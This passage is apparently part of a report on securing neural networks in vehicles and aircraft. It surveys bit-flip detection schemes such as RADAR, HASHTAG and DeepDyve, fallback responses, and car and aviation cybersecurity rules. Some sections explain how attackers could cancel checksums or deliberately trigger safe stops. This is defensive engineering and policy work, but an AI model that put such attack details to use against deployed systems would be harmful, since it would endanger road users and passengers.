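A check can also be part of the calculation itself. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, check the weights as the chip fetches them from memory, so it can raise the alarm before the network uses a damaged one. They divide the 8-bit weights into groups and store two reference bits for each group. If M is the sum of the weights in a group, the two bits are

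A = ⌊M ÷ 256⌋ mod 2 and B = ⌊M ÷ 128⌋ mod 2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and mod 2 gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. Flipping the top bit of one weight changes the sum by exactly 128, so it always changes B.

Suppose a group contains the weights 5, −50, 80 and 12. Their sum is 47, and both reference bits are 0.

1. An attacker flips the top bit of the 5, which becomes −123. The sum falls to −81 and B changes to 1, which raises the alarm.
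2. The attacker also flips the top bit of the −50, which becomes 78. The sum is 47 again, and the check finds nothing.
3. To prevent this, the chip subtracts some weights instead of adding them, according to a secret key. If it subtracts the −50, the original sum is 147, with A = 0 and B = 1. After both flips the sum is −109 and A is 1, so the alarm goes off.

The chip also builds each group from weights that lie far apart in memory. An attacker who doesn't know the pattern can't tell which flips would cancel out.

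In simulated attacks that each flipped ten bits in ResNet-18, RADAR detected 9.6 of the flips on average. With 512 weights per group, the reference bits took up 5.6 kilobytes. The check added 1.8 per cent to ResNet-18's running time and 5.3 per cent to the much smaller ResNet-20's. The abstract's figure of under 1 per cent excludes the time spent regrouping the weights.

These percentages come from a simulated processor that took more than three seconds to process each picture. The check alone took 60 milliseconds, almost the length of two camera frames, so it would be too slow for a car unless the accelerator calculated the checksums itself.

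RADAR also repairs the model instantly by setting all the weights in a damaged group to zero. This works reasonably well because most weights are already close to zero, whereas the attack turns small weights into large ones. Ten bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.2 per cent. The repair restored it to 60.7 per cent with groups of 512 weights and to 66.3 per cent with groups of 128, which need four times as much storage. The abstract gives a figure of more than 69 per cent, but the detailed results don't support it.

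An attacker who knows about RADAR can avoid flipping the most significant bits. On ResNet-20, comparable damage then took about 30 flips instead of ten, and RADAR can detect those with a third reference bit per group. A bigger gap is that RADAR protects only the weights, not the biases. Abumandour and colleagues argue that it would therefore miss CoarseHammer, although they did not test this.

### Hashes of selected layers

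*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) saves time by hashing only the layers an attacker is most likely to target. It uses each weight's value and gradient to estimate how much the network's loss would change if the weight changed sign, then ranks each layer by its five most sensitive weights.

The method uses a Pearson hash, which processes the weights one byte at a time:

new hash = T(old hash XOR weight).

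XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The table T contains every number from 0 to 255 once, in random order. Because no number appears twice, two different values stay different after a step that uses the same weight. A single changed weight therefore always changes the final hash. If a second weight in the layer also changes, exactly one of its 256 possible values would cancel the first change, so the chance of missing the attack is 1 in 256. If the attacker changes several weights in each of three hashed layers, the chance of missing all three is about 1 in 17 million.

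HASHTAG detected all 50 simulated attacks on each of six networks by hashing one to five layers. It raised no false alarms, since unchanged weights always give the same hash. On a Jetson TX2 board, the check took 0.1 to 1.8 milliseconds, at most about 5 per cent of a 33-millisecond frame. *AccHashtag* moves the hashing to a dedicated circuit on an FPGA, which works in parallel with the network.

The perfect score should be read with some caution. A method that missed 5 per cent of attacks would still have about an 8 per cent chance of detecting 50 in a row. More importantly, all the attacks used the same search, which tends to pick certain layers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers they hash, but they did not design their test attacks to avoid those layers, whereas a real attacker would. It therefore seems wise to hash the sensitive layers often and all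 the others occasionally, as in the 100-megabyte example.

### Repairing flips as the weights load

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and restores the original bits. It protects the highest bits of the most sensitive layers with an error-correcting code and hides the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers, so the model needs no extra memory. It uses a secret key to spread neighbouring weights over different code blocks, which stops an attacker from overloading one block with many bit flips. In one test, 500 chosen bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.1 per cent, and correction restored it to 94.9 per cent.

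The researchers also designed a circuit that checks the weights as they enter a small accelerator. Detecting bit flips this way enlarges the chip by 0.41 per cent and causes no delay, but correcting them takes longer. The method also assumes that errors hit the protected layers but not the layers that hold the check bits, which a deliberate attacker has no reason to avoid.

### Checking what the network computes

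Every method so far checks the stored weights. In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) caused a misclassification of their choice without changing the weights, by disturbing an FPGA's clock once during the final step, when the network picks the highest score. A hash of the weights would not reveal this attack, the hardware Trojan in the accelerator, or GPUBreach's change to Nvidia's mathematics library.

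An alternative that takes little computation is to set limits on the values that pass between layers. The developer records the smallest and largest values during normal operation, and the vehicle raises an alarm if a value falls well outside that range. In *DeepDyve*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) compared such limits with their own method, which runs a small second network, the checker, beside the main one. The table shows how many of the wrong answers caused by bit flips each method detected.

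| Pictures | Limits, random flips | Limits, chosen flips | DeepDyve, random flips | DeepDyve, chosen flips | DeepDyve's extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs, 43 types | 3.2% | 0.1% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 2.6% |
| Objects, 10 categories | 9.1% | 44.5% | 75.9% | 97.9% | 9.1% |
| Objects, 100 categories | 13.0% | 99.0% | 80.8% | 99.6% | 27.4% |
| Objects, 200 categories | 12.7% | 99.9% | 83.0% | 99.98% | 36.8% |

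The limits were almost useless on traffic signs, the task closest to driving. As in the CoarseHammer attack, wrong values in an 8-bit network often stayed within the normal range.

DeepDyve did much better, but its overhead depends on how often the two networks disagree, because the main network then has to process the picture again. On average, the extra computation is

size of the checker relative to the main network + share of pictures on which they disagree.

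A checker 1 per cent of the main network's size that agrees with it on 80 per cent of pictures adds 21 per cent to the computation. A checker 5 per cent of the main network's size that agrees on 92 per cent adds only 13 per cent. Doubling the checker's size to 10 per cent raises agreement to 94 per cent, but the added computation rises to 16 per cent.

Li and colleagues reduce the disagreements by giving the checker an easier task. If the checker often confuses cats with dogs, for example, they merge the two categories. It then misses any fault that makes the model mistake a dog for a cat, so they merge only categories whose confusion does little harm. The harm can depend on the direction of the error, since mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign is more dangerous than the reverse.

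For a vehicle, the average processing time matters less than the worst case. On traffic signs, the networks disagreed on 1.25 per cent of pictures, which at 30 frames a second would mean a disagreement every 2.7 seconds on average. If the main network takes 20 milliseconds and the rest of the work takes 5, running the main network twice brings the total to 45 milliseconds, and the result arrives too late.

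A car could count disagreements instead of repeating the calculation. Suppose DeepDyve flags 9 per cent of frames before an attack and 96 per cent afterwards, as in the tests by Abumandour and colleagues, and the car raises an alarm when at least eight of ten consecutive frames are flagged. If the frames were independent, the car would detect the attack within a third of a second in 99 per cent of cases, and only about one in six million groups of ten normal frames would cause a false alarm. False alarms would be much more common in practice because real frames are not independent. For example, a lorry that causes disagreements may stay in view for several seconds.

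*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits inside the accelerator to take measurements of each layer, such as how many values are zero and how widely the others are spread. A small classifier then judges whether the pattern is normal. It detected attacks on image networks with up to 98 per cent accuracy and increased the running time by about 10 per cent. These figures come from a circuit design that nobody has yet built as a chip. An increase from 20 to 22 milliseconds would fit within the time available for each frame. But if the classifier misjudged even 2 per cent of normal frames, it would raise a false alarm every 1.7 seconds on average, so it too would need to combine evidence from several frames.

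### Why identical computers can agree on a wrong answer

Safety engineers often deal with faults by duplicating hardware. In a lockstep processor, two cores run the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. This works well against random faults. If each core independently has a one in 10,000 chance of an error in a given hour, both will have an error in the same hour once in 100 million hours on average, and even then the two errors would rarely match.

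Unlike random faults, tampering can easily affect both computers in the same way. If two identical computers load the same altered file, they make the same mistake on every frame, and the comparison finds no difference. Adding a third computer with the same file and taking a majority vote doesn't help, because all three agree on the wrong answer. A backdoor is a particular problem because the same trigger activates it in all three computers at the same moment.

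Lockstep can also fail against physical faults. Pareja and nils (2017) found that lockstep cores did not prevent fault injection in several car chips certified to ASIL-D, the highest safety level for car electronics. They used a fault to unlock one chip's protected debugging interface. A voltage disturbance can affect both cores in the same way, and comparing the cores does not check parts of the chip that are not duplicated. These chips were controllers rather than neural-network accelerators, but cars rely on such controllers to supervise their other computers.

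A deliberate attack is harder if the second computer runs a network with a different architecture, trained by another team on other data and signed with another key, so that one altered file or stolen key doesn't affect both. Its memory should also be separate, so that one Rowhammer attack can't reach both networks. This is expensive, and diverse networks disagree more often than identical ones even when nothing is wrong. Comparing two networks also doesn't show which one is right, so the vehicle needs a third source to compare against or a safe response that works without one.

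Comparing the network's output with another kind of sensor often takes less computation than checking the network's weights. If radar shows a solid object 60 metres ahead and the camera network reports an empty road, the car can slow down without first identifying which weight has changed.

### What a moving vehicle can do

A server can respond to an alarm by refusing requests and restarting. *RADAR* (Li et al.) lists three responses: halting the system, downloading clean weights, or letting a secondary system take over. A car in the fast lane or an aeroplane in flight can't just halt, because it has to keep making decisions.

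The table compares four responses for a car travelling at 30 m/s. The assumptions are that flash storage supplies data at 500 megabytes a second, the car brakes at 3 m/s² for a controlled stop and the driver needs eight seconds to take over.

| Response | Time | Distance | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reload a 100 MB model | 0.26 s | 8 m | Loader and an intact file |
| Switch to a simpler controller | 0.03 s | 1 m | Independent sensors and computer |
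| Controlled stop | 10 s | 150 m | Brakes, steering and some perception |
| Hand over to the driver | 8 s | 240 m | Automated driving until the driver takes over |

#### Reloading a clean copy

Of the 0.26 seconds, reading the file takes 0.2, decrypting it 0.01 and hashing it 0.05. Object tracking may be able to fill in for the eight frames the car misses. If the check has identified a single damaged 5-megabyte layer, rereading that layer takes only 10 milliseconds. The car could also set the damaged weights to zero, as RADAR does, and use the slightly worse network until the clean copy is ready.

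Reloading the network repairs flipped bits, but it is useless if the attacker has altered the stored file and its reference values. It can even help an attacker who uses CoarseHammer, which has to act while the network loads, because each reload gives the malicious program another opportunity. Before reloading, the computer should therefore stop programs that aren't needed for driving. It should then load the network into a reserved area of memory that those programs can't influence.

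#### Switching to a simpler controller

Run-time assurance combines a controller too complex to fully verify with a monitor and a backup controller that are both simple enough to fully verify. The complex controller controls the vehicle as long as the monitor calculates that the backup could still keep the vehicle safe. The backup takes over just before it would lose that ability.

The US Air Force has used this principle on F-16 fighters since 2014. The fighters' Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. It guards against pilot error, but the monitor would work the same way if a neural network made the error, because it depends on the aircraft's position and speed, whatever caused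 the dangerous course.

For a car, the monitor could compare the free distance ahead with the stopping distance:

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 30 m/s, with a delay of half a second and hard braking at 6 m/s², d is 15 + 75 = 90 metres. If a radar measures less than that, the backup brakes, whatever the camera network reports. The car doesn't have to find the flipped bit in time, which makes this a useful addition to hashing.

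A monitor protects only against dangers that it can measure independently of the network it checks. If it took its distances from an altered network, it would offer no protection. A map can supply the position of terrain but not of pedestrians, and no simple certified program can recognise pedestrians as well as a neural network does. The backup also needs its own computer and keys, or an intruder with administrator rights could switch it off.

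#### Stopping or handing over

A minimal-risk stop brings the car to a standstill in the least dangerous place it can reach, ideally on the hard shoulder. Changing lanes to get there requires good perception, which the car may have lost. Braking in its own lane requires less perception, but a stationary car in a tunnel or on a level crossing is a hazard.

Aircraft need a different plan. A small multirotor drone can hover or land if its position data is reliable, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Automatic landing is possible if the aircraft has separate, certified equipment for it. Garmin's Autoland, for example, which the FAA first certified in 2020, can land certain light aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated.

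Handing over to a person works well if that person is already in control. If PilotEye raised an integrity alarm, it could switch off and alert the pilot, who would go back to looking out of the window. A driver who has been reading a newspaper is a much weaker backup, and a robotaxi may have nobody on board who can drive. A remote operator can help a car that has already stopped, but would depend on a radio link and the same cameras the car uses.

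### Triggering the safe response on purpose

Any alarm that stops a vehicle gives an attacker a way to stop it, sometimes without computer skills. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They relied on the cars stopping when the software could not interpret something.

Most random bit flips barely affect a quantised network, but a hash check over all the weights raises an alarm even for a harmless one. If the car always responds by stopping, hashing lets an attacker take it out of service without the precision needed to damage the network. Error-correcting memory gives attackers a similar opportunity, because an error it can't correct may shut down every program on the GPU.

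Checks on the network's output could let an attacker stop cars without having access to them. A poster beside the road might fool the main network but not the checker, or the reverse. Every car that passed it would register a long series of disagreements between the two, and cars that treated these as signs of tampering would all stop at the same spot.

The damage could be much greater across a fleet, because an update with the wrong reference hashes would make every car detect a mismatch in a good model. The manufacturer should sign the hashes together with the model, and each car should check that the two match while it is parked, before it accepts the update. Even without an attack, many cars stopping at once can block traffic, as Waymo cars did at some junctions in San Francisco when a power cut switched off traffic lights in December 2025.

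A forced landing can be worse for a drone than a crash, because an opponent who can trigger one gets an undamaged computer and any data the drone has not erased.

A graded response makes such attacks less rewarding. After a single mismatch, the car can reload the affected layer, record the event and drive on. If mismatches recur, it can slow down and increase its distance from other vehicles. It stops only if reloading fails or readings from an independent sensor contradict the network's output. An attacker who spent several minutes preparing one bit flip would then reduce the car's perception for only a fraction of a second. Someone who could repeat the flip quickly would still eventually force the car to stop, but that is usually safer than driving on with a network the attacker can keep changing.

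A higher threshold for stopping also gives a real attack more time to do harm. Designers can set it lower where stopping is safe, as for a delivery robot on a pavement, and higher for a lorry on a motorway. Each vehicle should also keep the record where an intruder can't delete it, because a pattern of small, repaired errors across several vehicles may be the first sign that someone is testing an attack.

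## What do road-vehicle and aviation rules require?

Makers of cars and airliners must protect their products against tampering, but few of the binding rules mention neural networks. The rules cover stolen software, extracted keys and altered updates, and these categories apply reasonably well to a model file. They apply poorly to inferring a model's weights from a chip's emissions, so whether a maker has to defend against that depends mostly on its own risk assessment.

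### UN Regulation 155 and its list of threats

The main rule for cars is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). Manufacturers must comply with it to get type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle design, in any country that applies it. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The United States and China do not apply it.

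The approval authority first checks the manufacturer's processes for finding and treating security risks, and issues a certificate for up to three years. It then examines each vehicle type by reading the risk assessment and testing some of the security measures. The manufacturer has to keep monitoring for attacks until the last vehicle of the type is out of use, which could take decades, but it has to keep the approval documents for only ten years after production ends.

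An annex lists threats that every risk assessment must consider. Most of the attacks on a model have a counterpart there.

| Attack on the model | Nearest threat in the annex | Listed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the stored file | Extraction of proprietary software | Access control |
| Obtaining the weight key | Extraction of cryptographic keys | Secure key storage |
| Using a hidden loader or debug port | Leftovers from development | Good development practice and testing |
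| Installing an altered model | Compromised update procedures | Secure update procedures |
| Reinstalling an old model | Replay attacks that downgrade software | Checks on the authenticity of messages |
| Trojan in the accelerator | Hardware engineered to enable an attack | Good development practice |
| Rowhammer | Malicious software in general | Access control |
| Measuring weights from emissions | None that clearly fits | None |

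The annex does not mention AI models, weights or side channels. One entry includes "interfering radiations", but it concerns the vehicle's communication channels. Another covers changes to the parameters of key functions, such as brake data and airbag thresholds. The weights of a neural network that triggers the brakes could reasonably count as such parameters, although the drafters probably had ordinary settings in mind.

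These gaps matter less than they seem, because the manufacturer must also assess any other relevant risk. A carmaker that uses a GPU similar to the Jetson's would struggle to argue that BarraCUDA is irrelevant. But the regulation requires only proportionate protection, and the carmaker could reasonably rate an attack that takes days on a laboratory bench as low risk.

Governments are still adjusting the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs lists proposals from May 2026, including one to exempt ordinary equipment that only draws power from the vehicle. That change would not affect model protection.

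### The other rules and standards for cars

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it demands | Relevance to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Manufacturers seeking type approval where it applies | Controlled and authenticated software updates | Altered updates |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Nobody by law; often suppliers, by contract | Threat analysis throughout the vehicle's life | Whatever the analyst includes |
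| ISO 26262 (2018) | Nobody by law; often suppliers, by contract | Control of hazards from malfunctioning electronics | Accidental bit flips |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Nobody by law | Evidence that AI components are safe | Errors in data, training and hardware |
| China's GB 44495-2024 | Manufacturers selling cars in China | Security processes and specified technical tests | Start-up code, updates and keys |
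| US connected-vehicle rule (2025) | Importers and manufacturers selling cars in the US | No Chinese or Russian software for connectivity or automated driving | Origin of the software only |

UN Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to determine before each update whether the update affects any type-approved system. The manufacturer must also keep data, such as hashes, for checking the integrity of each software version. If the manufacturer treats the model file as part of that software, an investigator could later use those hashes to check whether someone had replaced the model.

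Carmakers usually follow ISO/SAE 21434 to meet Regulation 155. Under this standard, an analyst rates how feasible an attack is and how much it could harm road users through injury, financial loss, loss of function or loss of privacy. Model theft can score low on harm because its immediate victim is the carmaker. But if the stolen copy also helps the thief attack other cars, the analyst should assess the theft and the later attack together and give the theft the same severity as the attack.

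ISO 26262 deals with safety rather than security. It covers bit flips that happen by chance, and its probability calculations are reasonable for those. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this approach to AI components. The calculations assume that faults are independent, so they don't apply to deliberate tampering. Carmakers need the security analysis for that.

China's standard is more specific than Regulation 155. It requires the on-board update system either to protect its start-up code against tampering or to refuse to start if someone has altered that code. The standard has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026, and manufacturers have until January 2028 to make older types comply. It has no special provisions for neural-network weights.

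The US rule bans certain software from model year 2027 and certain connectivity hardware from model year 2030, but it does not require carmakers to encrypt their AI models. The United States has no equivalent of Regulation 155. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the road-safety agency NHTSA can order a recall if a security flaw amounts to a safety defect.

### Aircraft rules focus on electronic access

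Aviation authorities generally accept two industry standards as a way to show that an aircraft is secure. DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe) describes the process, and DO-356A (ED-203A) describes the methods. Both cover "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", which includes malware and forged data but excludes physical attacks.

The rules therefore cover an altered model loaded through a maintenance laptop, but not a voltage fault or a probe over the chip. This boundary makes sense for safety, since someone with tools and time alone with an aircraft has simpler ways to damage it. But it leaves out someone who buys a used unit, copies its model and uses the copy to prepare an attack through the camera.

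#### The United States

The FAA still has no general cybersecurity rule for aircraft designs. Instead, it sets special conditions for individual designs whose features the existing rules don't cover. According to GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit office, the applicant assesses the risks, FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture, and tests on a prototype must show that the protections work. If the protection depends on the airline, the airline must also run a network security programme that prevents malicious changes to the aircraft's software.

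In August 2024 the FAA proposed turning these conditions into a permanent rule for transport aeroplanes, engines and propellers. As of 1 June 2026 it had not sent a final version to the White House budget office, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), and in July GAO still described the rule as a proposal. The final rule may do little to protect a system like PilotEye in a light aircraft, because the only aircraft the proposal covers are those in the larger transport category.

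According to GAO, a 2024 law requires the FAA to establish a process and timeline for regularly screening software-based aircraft systems for signs of compromise. If the FAA applies this screening to neural networks, an operator could hash the stored model between flights, although this would miss bit flips in working memory during a flight.

#### Europe

EASA has had a security requirement for the design of large aeroplanes since 2021. A newer set of rules, Part-IS, binds organisations instead of products. It applies to design and production companies, airlines, maintenance firms and others whose information systems could affect safety. These organisations have to assess their risks, control their suppliers and report serious incidents. JD Supra's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* gives 22 February 2026 as the date of application, with another 18 months to reach full compliance. (Design and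 production companies came under the rules in October 2025.)

Part-IS may protect better against altered models than its general wording suggests. It covers the supplier's build system and the airline's software library, where an attacker could change a model before it reaches any aircraft. It protects less against theft, because it addresses information-security risks to aviation safety rather than the loss of trade secrets itself.

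EASA's proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, are not yet binding. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that the framework covers robustness tests, configuration control and monitoring after deployment. EASA suggests that regulators ask, among other things, how an operator would detect cyber threats and unexpected behaviour. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

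EASA also publishes guidance ahead of its rules to help applicants, but this guidance is not law. An existing edition has a section on information security for machine learning. A new draft, which was open for comment until August, extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human present.

The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983 or ED-324, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, and it is unclear whether the committee met it. EUROCAE planned a separate report on the information security of AI systems for the end of 2026. Applicants may therefore have an agreed method for showing that a network was developed properly before they have one for showing that nobody can alter it.

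| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status in October 2026 | Relevance to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-326A and DO-356A | Applicants that use them to show compliance | In use | Altered files; no physical attacks |
| FAA special conditions | Applicant for the particular design | In force case by case | Unauthorised access and changes |
| FAA cybersecurity rule | Makers of transport aeroplanes, engines and propellers | Proposed | Unauthorised electronic access |
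| Part-IS | Aviation organisations in the EU | In force, with time to reach full compliance | Build systems, software libraries and suppliers |
| NPA 2025-07 | Nobody yet | Proposed | General AI assurance |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Nobody by law | Publication due in 2026 | Development of the network |

### What the EU AI Act adds

Most of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to safety components in cars and aircraft, because these already have their own approval laws. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle and aviation rules. This has led to a draft for aviation, NPA 2025-07, but there seems to be no comparable draft for cars yet.

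Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, deceptive inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard, repeats this list and adds criteria for judging whether a countermeasure is good enough.

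The term "confidentiality attacks" can cover both copying a model file and measuring its weights with a probe. The Act explicitly mentions model poisoning, but only for components used in training. If an attacker tampers with the weights later, using Rowhammer or a replaced file, the general duty to resist alteration applies.

It is also debatable whether an owner who alters the model in their own car is an unauthorised third party. A carmaker would say yes because the altered car endangers other people, but an owner could answer that the car is theirs. The EU should settle this when it writes the vehicle rules, because owners have better physical access than any other attacker.

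### One flaw in a car and an aircraft

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the start-up code of an AI accelerator chip that lets anyone who opens the case install an altered model. A carmaker uses the chip to detect pedestrians, and an avionics company uses it in a level C traffic-detection system. Both products have European approval. The chip maker has written a fix.

| | Car | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
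| Who must act | Carmaker, including for its suppliers' parts | Equipment maker and the holder of the design approval |
| Who can make the fix compulsory | Approval authority | EASA, through an airworthiness directive |
| What needs new tests | Start-up protection, and any approved function that the update affects | Changed software, its effects on the system, and the security assessment |
| Who installs the fix | The car itself, or a workshop | A mechanic, on each aircraft |
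| How long the flaw may remain | A "reasonable timeframe" | Until the directive's deadline; no fixed limit without a directive |

#### The car

The carmaker first decides how serious the flaw is. It may rate the risk as moderate if an attacker has to open the hardware's case and can affect only one car at a time. The risk is much higher if one stolen key would give access to the whole fleet. Regulation 155 sets no deadline in days for either situation.

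The carmaker must notify the authority if the fix affects the vehicle's technical cybersecurity performance or the approval documents. The authority can decide that the existing approval still covers the car, or require another assessment and perhaps a new test report. Guidelines from the Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) separate the audit of the manufacturer from the testing of the vehicle, so a fix to one model need not reopen the whole audit.

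Retesting the network should be easy if its weights and arithmetic stay the same. The carmaker can run recorded frames through the old and new versions and check that every output is identical. Running 100,000 frames takes about 56 minutes at 30 frames a second. Most of the delay will probably come from writing the fix, reviewing it and releasing it gradually.

If the flaw is in code fixed in the chip, an update cannot remove it. The carmaker can replace the computers, add another protection, or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must report at least once a year on whether its protections still work, and the authority can demand improvements or withdraw the approval. But withdrawal mainly stops the sale of new cars, so cars already on the road could keep the flaw until their owners scrap them.

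#### The aircraft

EU rules generally give the company 72 hours to report a possible unsafe condition to the authority. The design-approval holder then investigates and proposes a fix. If EASA agrees that the condition is unsafe, it can issue a directive with a deadline, after which an aircraft without the fix may not fly. But if the attack requires opening the hardware's case, the company may argue that the security standards don't cover it because it is a physical attack. EASA could still act if it considered the danger serious enough.

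The higher the function's design assurance level, the more testing the new code needs. Replacing the chip would take more work, because some of the assurance evidence would have to be re-examined for the new inference hardware. In the meantime, the operator could switch off a traffic-detection system if the rules for that aircraft allow flight without it.

Some Bombardier business jets had maintenance ports that people could reach without authorisation. The fix, a physical lock, was simple but slow to arrive.

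| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2022 | Bombardier publishes instructions for fitting the locks |
| 15 January 2025 | Canada makes the locks compulsory, with six months to comply from 29 January |
| July 2025 | The FAA sends its own directive to known US owners |
| 17 February 2026 | The FAA extends the directive to everyone |
| 4 September 2026 | US deadline |

Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Directive CF-2025-03* (2025) required only the installation of locks, with no changes to neural networks or flight software. National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) puts the cost at $887 for each of 1,313 US aircraft, or about $1.2 million in total. Yet more than four years passed between Bombardier's instructions and the final US deadline. Many owners may have fitted the locks much earlier, but the rules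 allowed others to wait.

#### Why re-approval can discourage repairs

Certification works best when a product stays the same, but security often requires quick changes. If every fix needs expensive new certification evidence, a manufacturer has a reason to delay small fixes and release them together. Skipping the evidence would be worse, because a hurried update can disable a whole fleet.

Designers can reduce the conflict by keeping the start-up code, the keys and the model in separate parts, so that changing one leaves the others identical bit for bit. They should also prefer defences that do not alter the network, such as encrypting the model file. But the random layer versions that Kurian and colleagues tested on the Edge TPU require retraining, so an aircraft maker would have to certify what is in effect a new model.

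### The dispute over access

Manufacturers have good reasons to seal their computers. They want to protect expensive models, and an owner who alters a driving network can endanger strangers. Regulation 155 gives them another reason by listing open debug ports and software extraction as threats. Sealing also protects income from paid features. According to Chaos Computer Club, the TU Berlin group's attack on Tesla's infotainment computer temporarily unlocked such features.

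But the regulation explicitly leaves access to vehicles and their data to other laws, so it does not give manufacturers a general right to keep others out. Those laws treat investigators, repairers and researchers differently.

#### Crash investigators

Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to build in the means to analyse attacks, but does not require them to share those means with outside investigators. In a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, an expert for the victims recovered data that Tesla had said it could not find, according to press reports. The data came from the car's Autopilot computer. A jury held Tesla partly responsible in 2025. Stronger encryption would have protected the owner's recordings from thieves, but it could have left the court dependent on Tesla for the data.

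Official accident investigators have stronger powers in aviation than on the road. EU law gives them immediate access to the aircraft, its contents and its recorders, even if the manufacturer objects. Car crash investigators need similar powers when a neural network was driving. They would also need a protected record of the model's hash from before the crash, because restarting the computer can erase evidence of a flipped bit.

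#### Repairers

Fiat Chrysler's Italian company, citing cybersecurity, made independent workshops register and pay before they could use certain diagnostic functions. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled against the company, holding that a manufacturer could not add access conditions that EU approval law did not contain. Lawmakers can still add security conditions, and some would be reasonable for functions that can rewrite driving software.

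American regulators had the same argument in 2023, when NHTSA told carmakers not to comply with a Massachusetts law on remote access to vehicle data, because attackers might use that access to control cars. The agency later accepted a short-range wireless connection as a safer solution. This compromise suits ordinary repairs because the mechanic is normally next to the car.

If a carmaker encrypts the weights with a key tied to one computer's hardware, a used replacement computer won't work until the carmaker's server issues a new weight key. The carmaker can refuse to issue the key or charge for it. A law could require the carmaker to serve independent workshops on fair terms without requiring it to reveal the weights.

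#### Security researchers

US copyright law normally forbids bypassing software locks, but a temporary exemption, which the government reviews every three years, allows good-faith security research on lawfully obtained devices. In the EU, protection for researchers varies by country. A ban on such research would not stop thieves from looking for weaknesses, and those of the Tegra X2 and Tesla's own chips became public because outsiders tested them. Manufacturers' worry is still understandable, because a published attack can help criminals before every car has a fix.

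Researchers do not always need the weights. A manufacturer could sell them a computer with administrator access that still decrypts the weights only inside the accelerator, as HW4 is designed to do. They could test the start-up process, run altered images and look for ways to replace the model. Someone searching for a hidden backdoor would probably need the weights, and could examine them at an independent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. Regulation 155 already lets approval authorities see trade secrets on a confidential basis, so this would not be entirely new to carmakers.
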